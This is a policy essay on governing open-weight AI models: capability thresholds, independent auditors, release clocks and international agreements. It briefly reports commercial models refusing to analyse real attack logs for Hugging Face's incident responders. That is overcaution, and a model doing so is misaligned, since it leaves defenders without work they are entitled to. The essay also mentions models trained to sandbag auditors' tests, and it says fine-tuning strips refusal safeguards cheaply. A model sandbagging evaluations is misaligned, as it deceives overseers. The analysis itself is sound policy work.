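Export controls are poorly suited to enforcing a threshold on published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule did not control the weights of any model that had been "published". In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

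In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint because training a leading model takes a lot of them. But chip controls can only slow the training of later models, not stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

Governments could also enforce a threshold through the companies that host models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run models for customers. That would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary businesses and harder for casual users to find. It would do little to stop an attacker who downloads a copy abroad. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models,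 Closed Minds* argues that governments should abandon export controls that do not achieve their purpose.

### An independent judge

An independent judge, instead of the developer, would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The judge could be an auditing firm or a public body such as AISI. It would examine the model within a fixed period and publish the reasons for its ruling.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, issue warnings and publish concerns, but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step. Evaluators with that access would see much more but would still have no power to hold back a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that any power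 to stop a system should be used, or at least tested under independent observation. A regulator could rehearse with a harmless model by ordering a hold and checking whether the developer and the hosting sites obeyed.

How much a judge can find out depends on the access the developer grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Only the lower two are feasible today, according to the paper, so a determined developer might still mislead an auditor, for instance by training its model to do badly on the expected tests. Developers who plan to release a model's weights have little reason to withhold them from a judge, who could then fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

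Agreeing on who should judge may be harder than agreeing on access. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues would require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit body to set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

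A public institute would not depend on fees from developers, but politicians control its budget and may want a national company to succeed. Neither side is likely to trust a judge picked by the other. They could borrow a method from labour arbitration, in which each side strikes names from a shared list until one remains. They would have to do this when they sign the agreement, because once a model is under examination, each side can guess how every candidate will rule.

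A 60-day deadline suits cyber risks better than biological ones. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra against its hardest network 12 times in four days, so 60 days would be more than enough for a similar test. The biology trial took almost eight months, and its result was unclear. For biology, the judge would have to rule on weaker evidence, and the parties would need to agree beforehand whether "cannot rule out" is enough.

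The law would also need a rule for missed testing deadlines. If the model must stay closed until testing is finished, a hostile regulator can block its release by delaying, but if the developer may publish once the deadline passes, it has a reason to obstruct the tests. One option is to extend the hold only for delays the developer caused.

If the judge published its reasons, both camps could check the ruling, though the judge would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. Publication may also face a legal obstacle. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is challenging a Californian disclosure law as compelled speech, and that a broad court ruling in the company's favour could endanger almost any law that makes companies disclose information. An institute that publishes its own findings would probably be safer from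 such a challenge, since it would not force a company to speak.

If necessary, AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluation before release, with the findings sent to a government institute. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to explain its decision in writing. Both camps might therefore agree to an outside evaluator that examines models and publishes its findings, but disagree about whether the evaluator can stop a release.

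### Graduated steps and a release clock

The consequences of crossing a threshold can take effect in stages. A developer could first give a model to selected defenders, then sell monitored hosted access, and publish the weights last. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the public could first use the model (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

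A release clock would turn such stages into a rule. When a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, defenders would have a fixed period to prepare. After that, anyone could publish a model with that ability unless a stated test failed. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* would make part of this process standard practice by generalising Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. As with Toner's adaptation buffer, openness advocates would face a delay instead of a permanent restriction.

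Suppose a six-month clock applies to American developers, foreign developers ignore it, and open models lag six months behind closed ones. In this hypothetical, the stated test is whether operators have repaired 90% of the serious flaws on an agreed list.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | A closed American model first shows the ability |
| 1 March | The judge confirms the crossing; the clock counts from 1 January |
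| January to June | Selected defenders use the closed model to find and repair flaws |
| 15 June | Operators have repaired only 70% of the flaws, so the test fails |
| 1 July | A foreign developer publishes an equally capable open model; American developers must wait another three months |
| 1 October | American developers may publish |

Until 1 July the clock protects people from an American developer that might have published early. From then until October it adds little protection, because attackers can download the foreign model. American businesses that want an open model with this ability would have to use the foreign one in the meantime. If the foreign developer took only four months, the clock would lose most of its protective value on 1 May.

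The parties could add a clause that ends the extension once a comparable foreign open model appears. Restriction advocates could rightly object that this lets the least careful developer in the world set the standard, but keeping equally capable American models closed would not prevent the harm. A better clause would still restrict American models that are clearly stronger than the foreign one, because publishing those would give attackers new capabilities. The judge would then have to compare the two models as well as apply the threshold.

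The start date also matters. If the clock began only when the judge ruled on 1 March, American developers would wait until September even if the test succeeded. Open developers will want an early start, while the owner of the closed model gains from a late one because it keeps competitors out for longer. If the clock starts when the ability first appears, even in a model the company uses only internally, the owner has less to gain by hiding it. Evaluators would need access to internal models to establish that date.

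Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders put a protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the clock in years, μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The formula assumes that both rates are constant. The table applies it to attackers who need six months on average, so λ is 2 per year.

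| Defenders' average time | Six-month clock | One-year clock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 67% |
| 6 months | 43% | 49% |
| 12 months | 26% | 32% |

If defenders need six months on average, doubling the length of the restriction raises their chance of success from 43% to 49%, while halving the time they need raises it to 63%. Funding repairs may therefore improve safety more than a longer restriction, and it requires no concession from openness advocates. The formula covers one typical protection and the rates are guesses, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact numbers. Commey recommends tying a release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected equipment, rather than to dates alone.

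Milestones can also restart the dispute. If hospitals have not installed their updates when the six months end, restriction advocates will ask for more time and openness advocates will reply that the hospitals may never be ready. Both can be right. Limiting the number of extensions would put an end date on the dispute, but the hospitals might still be unprotected when it arrives.

A clock can also delay defenders who did not get early access. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) makes a related complaint about Project Glasswing, which gave early access to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a long gap between private and public models could leave society less prepared if public models later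 improved suddenly. It also says that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that developers can more easily reduce the biological risk without hurting defenders, by making models refuse dangerous requests.

AI Frontiers rejects "enforced gaps" between open and closed models. If leading models gain a new dangerous ability every few months, starting a new clock for each one would produce such a gap for those abilities. Open developers who already lag by six months would lose little, but an open developer who caught up with the leaders would have to wait.

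### Guarantees for openness advocates

A deal that restricts models above a capability threshold without protecting those below it binds only openness advocates. Restriction advocates could win the restriction and then campaign for a lower threshold. Openness advocates can foresee this, so they have reason to oppose the restriction from the start, and they would lose nothing by breaking the deal once a model crosses the threshold.

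In the example of the bet, openness advocates gained 30 while models stayed open and then faced a loss of 100. Suppose a release clock reduces that loss to 40, and a guarantee for models still below the line is worth 60 to the advocates, who lose it if they overturn the restriction. Keeping the deal is then worth 20 more to them than breaking it.

A safe harbour could provide such a guarantee. The government would promise not to block a model that passed the agreed tests, and not to punish its developer for what others later did with it. Restriction advocates would give up some deterrence, but punishing a developer after publication would not bring the weights back anyway. The protection should depend on honest disclosure and on tests that include fine-tuning, or a developer could get a dangerous model through by hiding its abilities. A federal safe harbour might also leave developers exposed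 to stronger state laws, which none of the main bills before Congress would override.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a deal with leading laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This promise is more credible than one whose benefits all come at the start, because a laboratory that stopped publishing could lose a benefit it was still using. However, the protection mainly helps companies that sell closed models, and they might decline the deal if they valued secrecy more.

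Openness advocates may also want every restriction to expire unless somebody renews it, because they fear that a temporary limit will become permanent. But an expiry date reverses the legal default, so opponents could end the restriction by blocking its renewal in just one body. Even a short lapse would give developers time to publish.

The parties could let the independent judge renew a restriction after publishing new evidence, and require the decision several months before the restriction expires. The restriction would still be reviewed, but renewal would not depend on Congress acting in time. Openness advocates would have to trust the judge, and they might reasonably insist on a heavier burden of proof for each successive renewal.

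Researchers and smaller firms will also need access to models that remain closed, and general hosted access may not be enough. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, the commercial models it used refused to analyse the attack because the material contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own equipment, and used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey suggests giving identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, or a vetted model to run themselves. However, each private copy could leak, and neither option would satisfy someone who objects to a company deciding who qualifies. A public body could decide instead, under published criteria and with a right of appeal.

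### Removing dangerous abilities from the model

A developer can also try to make a model safe enough to publish. If this works, the model stays below the threshold and nobody has to enforce a restriction.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. It would have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below a threshold of 85%, but not one of 50%.

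The effect was probably small because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which customers want and developers keep improving. Defenders would also lose some of the ability that attackers lose. Still, Moonshot did this without any American obligation, and it published the weights on 4 November. The example is encouraging evidence that a foreign open developer may accept a somewhat less capable model in order to limit misuse.

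A threshold could tempt developers to remove just enough of a model's capabilities to pass, which is another reason for the judge to fine-tune the model before testing it.

Safeguards have become harder to remove, but they remain weak. Fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training within a few steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. A method called TAR withstood hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps. An attack of that length might cost only about $200 in computing. The largest open models have trillions of parameters, and it is unclear how the cost would change at that size.

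Even a strong safeguard weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of removing it falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, roughly in line with estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms, it falls by a factor of about 74 over three years. To keep the cost above $10,000 for that long, a developer would need a safeguard that costs about $740,000 to remove today. That would allow time to prepare defences, but it would not make the model permanently safe.

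In his statement on open weights, Amodei also mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training. This generally means training parts of a model to hold different abilities, so that a developer might remove the part with dangerous knowledge before publishing the rest. Amodei called such methods potentially promising but gave no figures. The approach would help a threshold compromise most if the remaining parts could not easily relearn the removed knowledge.

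Commey points out that removable safeguards may stop casual misuse even if sophisticated attackers strip them out. They would not justify releasing a model that one capable team could turn into a catastrophic weapon, but they could reduce harm from less dangerous models.

### What a threshold is worth if other countries ignore it

These devices are all weaker if they bind developers in only one country. By Raschka's estimate in December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, roughly twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that gap persists, an American rule that stops only models like Ergo will rarely keep a new ability from attackers, because they can already download a Chinese model that has it. The rule would matter more if the owner of a leading closed model decided to publish it.

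A national threshold can still trigger early warnings, defensive work and tests. Countries can also use access to their markets as leverage. According to CEPS, the EU's rules for models with systemic risk already apply to foreign developers who place a model on the European market. Access to that market, like access to the American one, is a weak incentive for a developer who only posts weights online.

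An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers of most leading models. Violations would be easier to detect than under many arms agreements, because everyone can see when a developer publishes weights. But detection cannot undo a release, so both governments would need to know about dangerous models before publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Shared tests of AI models could likewise reveal valuable secrets, so each government might prefer to run its own tests to a common standard and report the results.

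The talks in 2026 did not get that far. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control".

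Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this. None of these reported commitments sets a capability threshold, requires a test before release or limits the publication of weights.

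The incident channel could be a start, because a government that learns of a dangerous ability early can warn its own defenders. Biological weapons may be the easiest subject for a stronger agreement, as Amodei suggested. Agreement on cyber abilities is harder to reach, because each government may want to use them against the other. Until both governments accept a common limit, a threshold set by one can delay attackers only until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent model, even though it can delay that country's own developers indefinitely.
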